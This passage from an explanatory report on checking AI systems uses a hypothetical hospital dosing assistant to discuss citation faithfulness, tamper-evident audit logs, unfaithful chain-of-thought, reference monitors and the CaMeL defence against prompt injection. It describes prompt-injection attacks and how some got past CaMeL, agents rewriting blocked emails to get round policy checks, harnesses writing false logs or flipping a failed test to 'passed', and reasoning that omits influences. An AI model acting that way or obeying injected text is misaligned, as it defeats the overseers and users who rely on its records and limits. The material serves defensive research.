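With 1,500 characters per source, the agent supported its claims equally well whether or not it had the correct papers. With only 400, it scored higher for support when its sources were worse. Someone comparing two products on support alone could therefore choose the one that cites the wrong documents. The dosing assistant would make this kind of mistake if a nurse asked about a child's dose and it found the page on adult doses.

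Showing the model more text improved faithfulness but left citation recall near 0.40, because the search had missed more than half of the correct papers. Chaganti also tried repairing shorter reports after the agent wrote them, by deleting unsupported claims, rewriting them or changing their citations. Each repair raised faithfulness, but trustworthy coverage stayed near 0.19.

A paper missing from the original reference list may still be a good source, so these recall figures probably exaggerate how often the agent chose badly. More than half of the sentences in the longer reports had no citation, and the faithfulness scores do not cover them. The experiment also used one small model, which may make poorer use of its sources than a large commercial one. The experiment's advantage over CITETRACE is that the same model wrote from both sets of sources, so the difference in recall must come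 from the sources.

### From citations to whole answers

Whole answers fail much more often than single citations because an answer usually has several citations. Seo and colleagues write in their abstract that up to 96% of users meet at least one misleading citation, and in their introduction that up to 90% do. Their results support 96% as the maximum. The share of responses with at least one misleading citation was 96.1% for the worst model and 71.3% for the best, and it exceeded 90% for four models. But these are shares of responses, not users, and a user who asks several questions is more likely to meet a misleading citation than the rate for a single response.

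"Misleading" is also a strong word for some of these cases. A response counts if one of its citations fails on any score, so a science answer with nine good sources and one personal blog is included. Models that cite more also do worse on this measure, because each citation is another chance to fail, and a provider could improve its figure by removing citations at random. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku had similar rates of fidelity failure, 13.1% and 12.3%, but Sonnet averaged 12.7 citations per response and Haiku 5.3, so 62.9% of Sonnet's responses contained a fidelity failure, against 35.6% of Haiku's.

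If Sonnet's failures had been independent and every response had contained 12.7 citations, about 83% of its responses would have had at least one failure. The lower observed rate suggests that failures cluster, though some of the difference is due to responses varying in length.

The pattern is similar in medicine, where Wu and colleagues (2025), cited by Seo and colleagues, found that up to 90% of responses lacked full support from their sources. This figure also describes whole responses, so it is a poor guide to how often a single sentence lacks support.

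A good answer can come with bad citations. When asked how much vitamin A a gram of fish oil contains, all ten models in CITETRACE answered that ordinary fish oil has a negligible amount and that cod liver oil is a different product. But seven of the eight citations from Perplexity's Sonar and both from Gemini 3 Flash failed on fidelity, which a reader could not have known from the answers.

In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) scored citations and answers separately. They tested a model with 3 billion parameters on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two documents. The model answered 53.53% of the questions correctly, while its citation fidelity averaged 71.55%. They conclude that a system can handle its evidence well and still answer wrongly.

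"Fidelity" has a different meaning here from its meaning in CITETRACE. Faizan and Alharthi compared the titles of the cited documents with the titles that HotpotQA lists as necessary, and did not check whether the documents supported the answer. If *P* is the share of cited titles that are on the list and *R* is the share of the list that the model cited, the score for a question is

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

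A model that cites only one of the two necessary documents, and nothing else, has a precision (*P*) of 1 and a recall (*R*) of 0.5, so it scores about 0.67, or 67%. An average of 71.55% could therefore come from a model that usually finds only half of the evidence. The answer scores may be too low, because software compared each answer with a reference text and could reject a correct answer that was worded differently. The 18-point gap is between two different kinds of score, so it doesn't measure how many answers had sound citations but a wrong conclusion.

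They also examined causal use in one example, which asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two necessary documents. They then regenerated the answer ten times, each time leaving out a different one of the ten retrieved documents. By their measure, one cited document had only weak influence, while seven uncited ones had influenced the output. The measure makes this result hard to interpret. It runs from 0 to 1 according to how much the words and citations change, and it averaged 0.97 in this example. With ten documents, even the lowest score must have been about 0.65 or more, so "weak" meant only weaker than the others. Removing almost any document changed what the model wrote, which may reflect unstable wording more than reliance on particular sources.

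### How far to trust the measurements

Most of these rates depend on software that judges whether a page supports a sentence. For CITETRACE, three people checked GPT-4o mini's judgements on 200 examples of each type. It agreed with the majority of them on fidelity 90.5% of the time. The sample contained extra examples of rare failures, so this figure does not give its accuracy over the whole dataset, and correcting the totals for its mistakes would take further work. Seo and colleagues consider comparisons between models more reliable than the absolute rates, but warn that rankings could reverse within a few months as providers change their systems.

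They also call their failure rates conservative lower bounds, because forums and blogs often blocked their downloads and many of those pages would have failed on suitability. But their software also could not read PDFs, which made up about a quarter of the failed downloads, and many of these were research papers or official documents that would have passed. The missing forums and blogs therefore make the suitability failure rate too low, while the missing PDFs make it too high. For fidelity, there is no clear reason to think the missing pages were better or worse than the rest.

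Automatic judges are another source of error, since none of the scorers that Ding and colleagues tested was near the best on every dataset. They rated each scorer by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen supported sentence above an unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One entailment scorer reached 0.90 on a dataset of short claims but only 0.53 on a dataset of long answers. The best scorer on the long answers was BERTScore, which measures similarity of wording and meaning, at 0.91. No scorer did better than 0.62 on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions.

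Choosing the scorer with the best average on other datasets did not solve the problem, because on a new dataset it scored on average 0.172 lower than the best scorer for that dataset. Always using MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims against documents, reduced this gap to 0.044. A general language model with suitable instructions, the kind of judge used in CITETRACE, did not fall to chance level. However, it was not always the best scorer, cost about 100 times as much and could give different verdicts on the same text. Chaganti relied on an entailment model, so the collapse of a similar model is a reason for caution. He repeated his scoring with a purpose-built checker, which confirmed that showing the model more text improved support, but only roughly confirmed that the two sets of sources ended up equal.

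Ding and colleagues treat human judgements as the standard, but people may judge less strictly than researchers assume. A summary should count as faithful only if every sentence is supported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people accept a summary when most of its sentences are supported. If each supported sentence scores 1 and each unsupported sentence 0, the strict rule gives the summary its lowest sentence score, while the looser rule is closer to averaging the scores. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 on average.

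Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge each sentence in four collections of summaries, then compared both rules, the average score and the lowest score, with human labels. The average matched the human labels better for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. One wrong verdict can change the lowest score completely, so unreliable judges alone could have produced this pattern. To test this, the researchers labelled 492 sentences by hand and found that the judges made too few errors to explain it. They also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had objected to in summaries people had called faithful, and found that 61 were unsupported.

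These were summaries of single documents, so the effect may be larger or smaller for answers with citations. Judging one sentence at a time might not remove it, because Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency when they divided sentences into smaller claims. A sentence from the dosing assistant may state a drug, a dose, a frequency and a group of patients. A pharmacist who rates the whole sentence could pass it with only three of the four correct, so a hospital testing the assistant should ask for a separate verdict on each.

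## What an audit trail establishes

The dosing assistant's links show a nurse which page is meant to support each sentence. If a patient comes to harm, an investigator needs to know more, such as which body weight the assistant received, which version of the model ran and whether a pharmacist approved the dose. An audit trail can record these facts. Its trustworthiness depends on who wrote it and what stops them from changing it or leaving things out.

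### What to record

Some organisations keep only the question and the answer, which ISACA, an association for IT auditors, calls a transcript. In its example, a company's assistant answers a question about executives' pay correctly, using data that the person asking had no right to see. The transcript shows nothing wrong, because it doesn't include which data the assistant retrieved or whether any access check ran. For the dosing assistant, a fuller record of one answer would contain:

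- the input, meaning the nurse's question, the patient data sent with it and the maker's standing instructions to the model;
- the retrieved formulary pages, with their text and edition;
- the version of the model and of the software around it;
- the settings, including how much randomness the software allows when choosing words;
- tool calls, which are requests to other programs such as a dose calculator, with the values sent and returned;
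- the output as the nurse saw it, and any sentences the link-checker withheld;
- the time of each event; and
- human approvals, with who approved and exactly what they approved.

A long log can still lack the detail an auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the share of actions that appear in a log from the share of necessary details recorded for each action. An entry reading "dose calculator called" counts towards the first measure, but an auditor can't reconstruct the calculation from it. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, nobody can determine from the log whether the system followed the rule. For example, if a hospital requires a pharmacist to approve unusually high doses but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether a pharmacist approved them,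 however many entries it contains.

An audit trail should also include failed attempts. In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, a policy check blocks an AI agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them.

### A hash chain with three entries

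A log is poor evidence if its owner can edit it unnoticed. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, called a hash, and always gives the same code for the same text. In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from that entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

A toy version uses arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. Let *x* be the number that matters in an entry, *n* the entry's position and *h* its hash. The rule is

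*h*ₙ = the last three digits of (7 × *h*ₙ₋₁ + *n* + *x*ₙ),

with a starting value *h*₀ of 5. All figures are illustrative.

| Entry | Event | *x* | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant retrieves formulary page 212 | 212 | 5 | 248 |
| 2 | The assistant displays a dose of 80 mg | 80 | 248 | 818 |
| 3 | The nurse marks the answer as read at 10:04 | 1004 | 818 | 733 |

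For entry 2, 7 × 248 + 2 + 80 = 1,818, so the hash is 818.

Suppose the correct dose was 40 mg, and after the patient is harmed somebody changes the 80 in entry 2 to 40. An auditor who recomputes the hash gets 7 × 248 + 2 + 40 = 1,778, whose last three digits, 778, don't match the stored 818. If the culprit replaces 818 with 778, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 still contains 818 as its previous hash. Changing that to 778 changes entry 3's own hash from 733 to 453. The culprit can make the whole chain consistent by updating every later entry in this way. Only someone who kept a copy of the original final hash, 733, can then detect the forgery. That copy is also needed to detect the deletion of entry 3, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves.

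Real systems use a much stronger hash function than the toy rule, which would give a dose of 1,080 mg the same hash as 80 mg. Nobody is known to have found two texts with the same hash under SHA-256, a widely used standard. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, applies SHA-256 to the previous hash, the entry's number and its content. Its checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break. For sensitive text, the entry's hash covers a digest instead of the text itself, so an operator can erase the text later without breaking the chain. A hospital could delete patient data this way, but an auditor could then no longer read it.

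### Signatures, timestamps and attestation

To sign an entry digitally, the logger computes a signature from the entry and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text, but not whether the signer was the assistant or a person who had copied the key.

An outside timestamp shows that a hash existed by a certain time. The maker sends the latest hash to an independent service, which signs it with the date and time. If the service signs 733 at 11:00, anyone who rewrites the chain later will get a hash that doesn't match the signed one. The service never sees the entries, so it cannot tell whether they are true, and the timestamp doesn't expose a forgery finished before 11:00. These methods are old. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), Haber and Stornetta introduced linked hashes for timestamping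 documents, and Schneier and Kelsey later adapted the idea to protect logs on computers that an attacker might take over.

Hardware attestation provides evidence of which software ran. Some processors can compute a hash of a program as it loads and sign that hash with a key built into the chip. If the program then hashes the file containing the model's parameters, the processor can sign that hash too. An auditor compares the signed hashes with those of the version the maker tested. If the chip is sound and its manufacturer protected the keys, a match is evidence of conformance, meaning that the deployed system is the one described.

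Matching only the model would not be enough, because the same model can behave differently with other tools or instructions. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, says that an auditor checking conformance should also match the tool definitions and controls, such as approval steps, against those in force. If the assistant's maker rents its model from another company over the internet, only that provider can supply the attestation. Without it, the version number in the log is only what the provider reported.

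### Four properties of a record

These techniques protect different things, which a phrase such as "tamper-proof audit trail" tends to blur together.

| Property | Meaning | What can secure it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has altered the record since the logger wrote it | A hash chain whose latest hash an outsider holds |
| Completeness | The record omits nothing it should contain | A logger on a route that every action must take |
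| Authenticity | The record came from the system named | Signatures and attestation, if the keys are safe |
| Truth of content | What the record states is so | Comparison with evidence from outside the log |

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on a scale that rises from none to append-only, hash-chained and finally signed. A signed log would earn the top grade even if half of its entries were missing, so they measure coverage separately. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a hash-chained recorder for AI agents and states that completeness is not one of the system's goals. The recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that every event does.

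### Finding what a log leaves out

Zhao proves that a log written only by the system under audit cannot establish that the system always followed a rule. In the hospital example, two different histories of one night could produce the same log. In the first, the assistant gave three high doses, a pharmacist approved each, and the assistant logged all three. In the second, it also gave a fourth high dose without approval and did not log it. Any method that reads only the log must give the same result in both cases, so it cannot establish that a pharmacist approved every high dose. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they cover the same three entries.

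A single high dose with no matching entry in a complete approval log is enough to disprove the claim. Supporting it is harder, because an auditor needs a record that would show any violation and that the audited party does not write, such as the log of a gateway that no action can bypass.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this problem on coding agents. The software that runs such an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the record of the run. They added a hash chain to one harness and then made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 cases, because it only shows that nobody changed a record after the harness wrote it.

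To catch the false records, they kept a second log outside the harness, containing every message to and from the model, every process started and every file changed. A program compared the two logs in both directions for items that appeared in only one, and this exposed all 28 false records. In a stricter test, they set the comparison rules in advance, made 84 more runs of the same set of tasks with another company's model, and then altered copies of 66 of the resulting records. The comparison detected 64 of the alterations. In the 84 unaltered records, it never wrongly reported an invented or changed passage, but it found real omissions in 15 of them.

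These omissions came from SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the message and records neither the message nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, its records lacked tool calls the model had made, and nothing in the records suggested a gap.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in some records and tested whether language models and people could detect the change. One model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Another detected 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. The records were still useful for finding out what had gone wrong. Three models identified the fault that the agent had been working on in 74% to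 91% of runs with the record, but in at most 17% with only the final code.

Such second logs seem to be rare. Dai and colleagues had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A model from another company reached the same overall conclusion. Processing time is probably not the main obstacle, since Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

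In the hospital, the program that checks links could write the second log, because every sentence passes through it on the way to the nurse's screen. But if the maker runs both programs, it can alter both logs. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that outsiders must still trust the operator when an append-only log runs within the operator's own systems. The hospital would do better to run the display program itself, or to keep daily copies of the latest hash. It would also have to block other routes to the assistant. If nurses could reach it from their own phones, both logs might omit those answers and still agree.

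### A perfectly logged wrong dose

Suppose the trail is intact, complete and authentic, and the 70-kilogram patient is on the ward that stores weights in pounds. A nurse asks about a drug that the formulary lists at 1 mg per kilogram (an illustrative figure). The log shows that at 10:02 the assistant received a weight of 154, retrieved the correct page, multiplied 154 by 1 and displayed a dose of 154 mg with a valid link. The hospital's own display program logged the same answer. Every hash and signature verifies, but the dose should have been 70 mg.

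The trail accurately records that the assistant received the number 154 and displayed that dose. If the assistant had added a unit and logged "patient weight: 154 kg", that entry would be false, and the hash chain would protect it just as well. To find the error, an investigator has to compare the log with something outside it, such as the patient's real weight. The log then shows which number led to the dose and lets the hospital search for other patients from the same ward.

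A second log can reveal some false entries if it records evidence of the error. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed a failed software test to "passed" before the result reached the model or the log of its messages, so that log contained the false result. A separate log of processes revealed the change because the operating system had recorded that the test program ended with an error. This worked in all 11 runs where the test had failed. A process log would not catch the error in the patient's weight, because nothing in the hospital's computers failed when the ward sent 154.

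It is also easy to read too much into an approval. In a case Zhao constructed for teaching, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation from the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval. The firm's policy required the server's approval, so the email broke the policy, whatever the user intended. Even a valid approval shows only that somebody using an account approved a particular action at a particular time. A pharmacist might approve 154 mg without noticing the weight, and the log entry would look the same as if the pharmacist had checked it.

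### Replaying a run

If an investigator reruns the assistant with the inputs from the log, the new answer can differ from the old one even if the log is accurate. Language models usually choose each word partly at random from several likely candidates, so the software has to record the random numbers as well as the question. The supplier may also have updated the model without changing the model's name, a tool may return a different result, and the formulary may be in a new edition.

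The results of the arithmetic can also vary with randomness switched off. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the result. With rounding to three significant figures at each step, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. A server that handles many users' requests together may add the same numbers in different orders at different times. If two candidate words are almost equally likely, the difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may change too.

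A replay that differs from the log is weak evidence that somebody falsified the log. If an AI assistant gives the wrong dose in 5% of runs with the same input (an illustrative figure), about 19 of every 20 replays will not reproduce the error.

Engineers can remove most of this variation by fixing the model version, the documents, the random numbers and the order of arithmetic, and by feeding in the recorded results of tool calls. An exact replay of the pounds case would then display 154 mg again. That would show that the log contains everything needed to produce the answer and that the named model could have produced it, but the dose would still be wrong. A replay is more informative when the investigator changes one input. If entering a weight of 70 instead of 154 lowers the dose to 70 mg, the weight explains the error.

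### Written reasoning as a log

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Logging this text appears to add a record of why the model answered as it did, which the other entries lack. Hashes and signatures can show that the model wrote the text, but not that the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually drove the answer. Faithfulness is a question of truth of content. It resembles causal use for citations, where a page may support a sentence that the model produced without using the page.

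One way to test faithfulness is to insert a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version in which a model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the same question with a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a particular option it did not choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers can check whether its reasoning reflects that influence.

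*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a test of this kind on 12 reasoning models with public parameters. The test used 498 questions and six types of misleading hint, including a professor's opinion, a supposed earlier answer and leaked confidential information. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words connected with the hint.

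| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of the 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A log of answers alone would therefore have omitted the hint in about two-thirds of cases, and a log that included the reasoning would have omitted it in about one in eight. The share of cases with hint words in the reasoning but not the answer varied widely by model, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

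Word-matching is a crude method, as Young acknowledges, because a model can refer to a hint in other words. It can also count references that aren't there. His list includes "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning, so some of the gap between reasoning and answers may reflect only their lengths. He also defines an influenced case more loosely than the professor test does, requiring only that the final answer match the hint, so his count may include questions that the model would have got wrong in the same way without one. Other methods give less favourable results. Young reports that a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found faithfulness as low as 25% for some types of hint, and that judging the text differently can change the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points.

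Another kind of test changes the reasoning itself. Researchers cut it short, insert a mistake or reword it, and let the model answer from the altered text. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the part they changed. Young summarises several such results. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues found that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes. Ye and colleagues (2026) found that steps after roughly the first 70% to 85% of the reasoning had less and less effect on the answer. Boppana and colleagues (2026) instead examined the models' internal activity, and found that models often settled on an answer early and went on writing. These results do not prove that the written steps played no part in the original answer, since a model may be able to reach the same answer in more than one way.

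The reasoning text is still worth keeping. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model may leave out one influence and still describe others accurately. In Young's own figures, reasoning reveals far more than answers do. In the pounds case, an investigator who finds "the patient weighs 154 kg" in the reasoning has a lead to check against the patient's real weight and then test by replay. However, the absence of a suspicious passage is only weak evidence that nothing improper influenced the answer.

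This source of evidence may also become less useful as models change. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, showed that its reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisations that use it monitor its operation.

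Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a database. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the appliedAI Institute advises providers to work out what to record from the system's purpose and a risk assessment. Article 12 doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or a second log. Zhao objects that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them, so a provider could comply and still be unable to prove that a pharmacist approved every high dose.

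The duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it without changing the wording of Article 12. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics and recruitment, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, it will apply from 2 August 2028. The dosing assistant would probably belong to the Annex I group if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, and it may limit the logging duty for those products.

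Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the design did not change significantly, a private hospital that installed the assistant in 2027 could therefore keep using it without Article 12 ever requiring the assistant to produce a log.

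## Limits enforced by the software around a model

An audit trail records a wrong dose only after the assistant has displayed it. The maker has to build a limit into the software around the model to keep a wrong dose off the screen. Structural claims about such limits are the easiest to verify because engineers can read ordinary code line by line, which nobody can yet do with a language model's parameters.

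### Anderson's three conditions

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it feared that one of them might write a program to read secret files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), by the consultant James Anderson, described a defence called a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt to use a file, program or device against a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking.

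1. It must always be invoked, so that no request can go around it.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

He gives the HIS 635 mainframe as an example of failure. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. But to read or write data, a program had to call the operating system, which ran with that check switched off. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism would not have helped, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely. Teams hired to break in had also succeeded several times.

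The defence does not depend on how the user's program behaves, so it also suits a language model whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. In the dosing assistant, the checking mechanism is the program that withholds any sentence without a working link.

The link-checker is not always invoked if, for example, the hospital prints a nightly handover sheet with answers taken straight from the model. Anderson says that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two conditions itself. The software that prints the sheet would therefore need as much scrutiny as the link-checker.

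If the assistant has permission to add pages to the formulary, it can tamper with the check without changing the link-checker's code, by creating a page and linking to it. The maker therefore has to protect the list of valid pages as well as the code.

The third condition restricts what the maker can guarantee. A short program can check whether a page exists, and engineers may be able to prove it works as specified. To withhold sentences that their pages don't support, the maker would need something like a second language model to judge whether each page supports its sentence, and nobody could test that model completely.

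### An assistant that can only quote

Suppose the maker now lets the assistant select text but not write it. When the nurse asks a question, the model returns only the number of a formulary page and the numbers of the paragraphs it has chosen. A separate program copies those paragraphs to the screen. GopherCite wrote its own claim and added a quotation as evidence, but in this design none of the model's own words reach the nurse, so it cannot invent or misquote a dose.

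The guarantee depends on how short a quotation can be. If the model could quote single words, it could assemble almost any sentence from the formulary's vocabulary. If it could quote part of a sentence, it could drop "Do not" from "Do not give 40 mg to patients with kidney failure." Requiring whole paragraphs prevents both, although the quotation may still omit an important warning in the next paragraph.

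If the formulary has, say, 3,000 paragraphs, pharmacists can check in advance everything the assistant could display, but not whether the model will choose the right paragraph for each question. It may accurately quote the adult dose when the patient is a child, or a paragraph about a different drug with a similar name. The assistant will also repeat, word for word, any error the pharmacists missed.

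This assistant is also less useful, because it can't multiply a dose per kilogram by a patient's weight. The nurse has to do the arithmetic and may get it wrong.

### A simple controller in reserve

A neural network that steers a vehicle continuously produces new commands, so engineers cannot approve each one in advance. In the Simplex architecture, they keep a simpler controller ready to take over from the network. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture's three parts. The high-performance controller, here the neural network, normally operates the machine. The safe controller can do less, often little more than stop the machine, but engineers understand how it behaves. A safety monitor watches the machine and switches to the safe controller when it detects danger.

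The design was tested on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps upright by rotating an arm beneath it. For a machine this simple, engineers can calculate a set of positions and speeds from which the safe controller will bring the rod back to balance. The monitor only has to check whether the pendulum is still within that set, not how the network works or whether its commands are sensible. The guarantee holds if the equations describe the real pendulum well and the monitor switches to the safe controller in time, though the network can still perform badly within the set.

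The network also runs in one virtual machine, while the monitor and the safe controller run in another. Only the second machine operates the motor, so every command from the network has to pass through it. If the network's software crashes, responds too late or is attacked, the safe controller can still take over.

Their other test machine, a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner, was harder to protect. When engineers cannot write equations for every dangerous situation, they can set a "safety envelope", such as a maximum speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. The envelope is useful only if the rover detects the obstacles. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many guards need machine learning for this kind of detection, as when a self-driving car must recognise other vehicles. Such a guard is too complex to meet Anderson's third condition, so they propose protecting it with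 further guards that are simpler or work differently.

For the dosing assistant, the monitor could be a short program that compares each dose with the formulary's maximum and shows the formulary page instead if the dose is too high. Suppose the maximum is 100 mg and the normal dose is 1 mg per kilogram. On the ward that stores weights in pounds, this program would block the 154 mg dose for the 70-kilogram patient. But a 20-kilogram child's weight would appear as 44, and the program would allow a 44 mg dose when the right dose is 20 mg. A monitor that recalculated the dose from the recorded weight would miss both errors, because it would use the same wrong number as the assistant. How much safety a backup adds depends partly on how often it fails in the same cases as the main component.

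The fallback must also be safe. A rover can usually stop safely, but a nurse treating a patient in cardiac arrest may be worse off if the assistant withholds a dose and shows a long page instead.

### CaMeL

Some assistants can also take actions, such as sending emails. They are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a document and the model obeys them as if they came from the user. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, restricts what an assistant can do after reading such a document.

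Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a CaMeL example in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request in four steps.

1. A "privileged" language model reads the request, but not the notes, and writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the two details, fetches the document and sends it.
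2. Ordinary software runs this program. To extract the details, it calls a second, "quarantined" model, which reads the notes but cannot use any tools.
3. The software tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Bob's address carries a tag showing that it came from the notes, and anything derived from the address inherits that tag.
4. Before each tool call, the software applies a policy, which is a piece of code that inspects the tags. A policy might allow emails only to trusted addresses and ask the user about any others.

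An attacker who writes "forward every file to me" in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the notes. Willison had proposed separating the two models in this way in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could still replace Bob's address in the notes, so that a planned step of the program would send the document to the attacker. They added the tags and policies to prevent this.

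An attacker who can edit the notes can still put false information into a summary that the policies allow the user to see. The program may also be a poor plan for the user's request. Ma and Schmid (2026) similarly acknowledge in *SecureClaw* that the policy in their own defence may allow an action the user did not want.

### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

The AgentDojo benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks, such as managing a bank account, and hides attacks in the data they read. Ma and Schmid report that an undefended agent using GPT-4o mini completed 70.1% of the tasks and that 31.5% of 629 attacks on it succeeded.

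In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on and off. They used different models and only this part of the benchmark, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the undefended agent. They gave the agent each of the 16 tasks three times without attacks. Some runs with attacks did not finish, and the table omits them.

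| Model | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

Even without policies, nearly all the attacks failed. Turning the policies on stopped the few that had succeeded, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The mix of attacks makes the policies seem less necessary than they are. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve, so the plan alone stopped it. An attacker who knew that the policies were off could concentrate on the other third.

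Two of the successful attacks exploited a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that included an instruction for each available tool and used the file's contents to select which ones to run. The file's contents therefore controlled the agent's actions again, even though the privileged model never read them.

Other designs may interfere less with ordinary tasks. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that checks each tool call against rules derived from a written policy. On one set of AgentDojo tasks, the gate reduced the rate of successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 8.3 percentage points. The 8.3-point figure comes from only 48 runs.

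Debenedetti and colleagues do not claim to have solved prompt injection. In passages that Willison quotes, they acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that frequent requests for approval can tire them. He adds that tired users may start to approve everything.

According to Garby and colleagues, the CaMeL paper also excludes an attack in which the user tells the agent to make whatever payment a file requests, and the attacker has changed the file. The agent then does exactly what the user asked. Tracking where the payment details came from cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a false one, so the software must either block payments based on the file or risk paying the attacker.

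Some useful tasks don't fit the design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that if the steps of a task are written in an untrusted document, the planning model cannot know them without reading it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three further gaps: CaMeL trusts the initial prompt, an attacker may manipulate the output, and secrets may leak through side channels such as the time a step takes.

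### A true design claim and a false deployment claim

CaMeL's policies depend on correct tags, and Garby and colleagues found errors in the code that assigns them. For instance, a program can set a variable to "rich" and change it only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, and CaMeL doesn't tag the variable as derived from the balance. The variable reveals that the balance is high, but the policies treat it as public. Garby and colleagues also found that untrusted text could lose its tag when a program inserted it into a longer piece of text.

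A developer can also combine sound components in a way the guarantee does not cover. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no extra policies. One searched a database, one sent messages, and the third coordinated the other two. The researchers asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, and hid in the database an instruction to email the data elsewhere.

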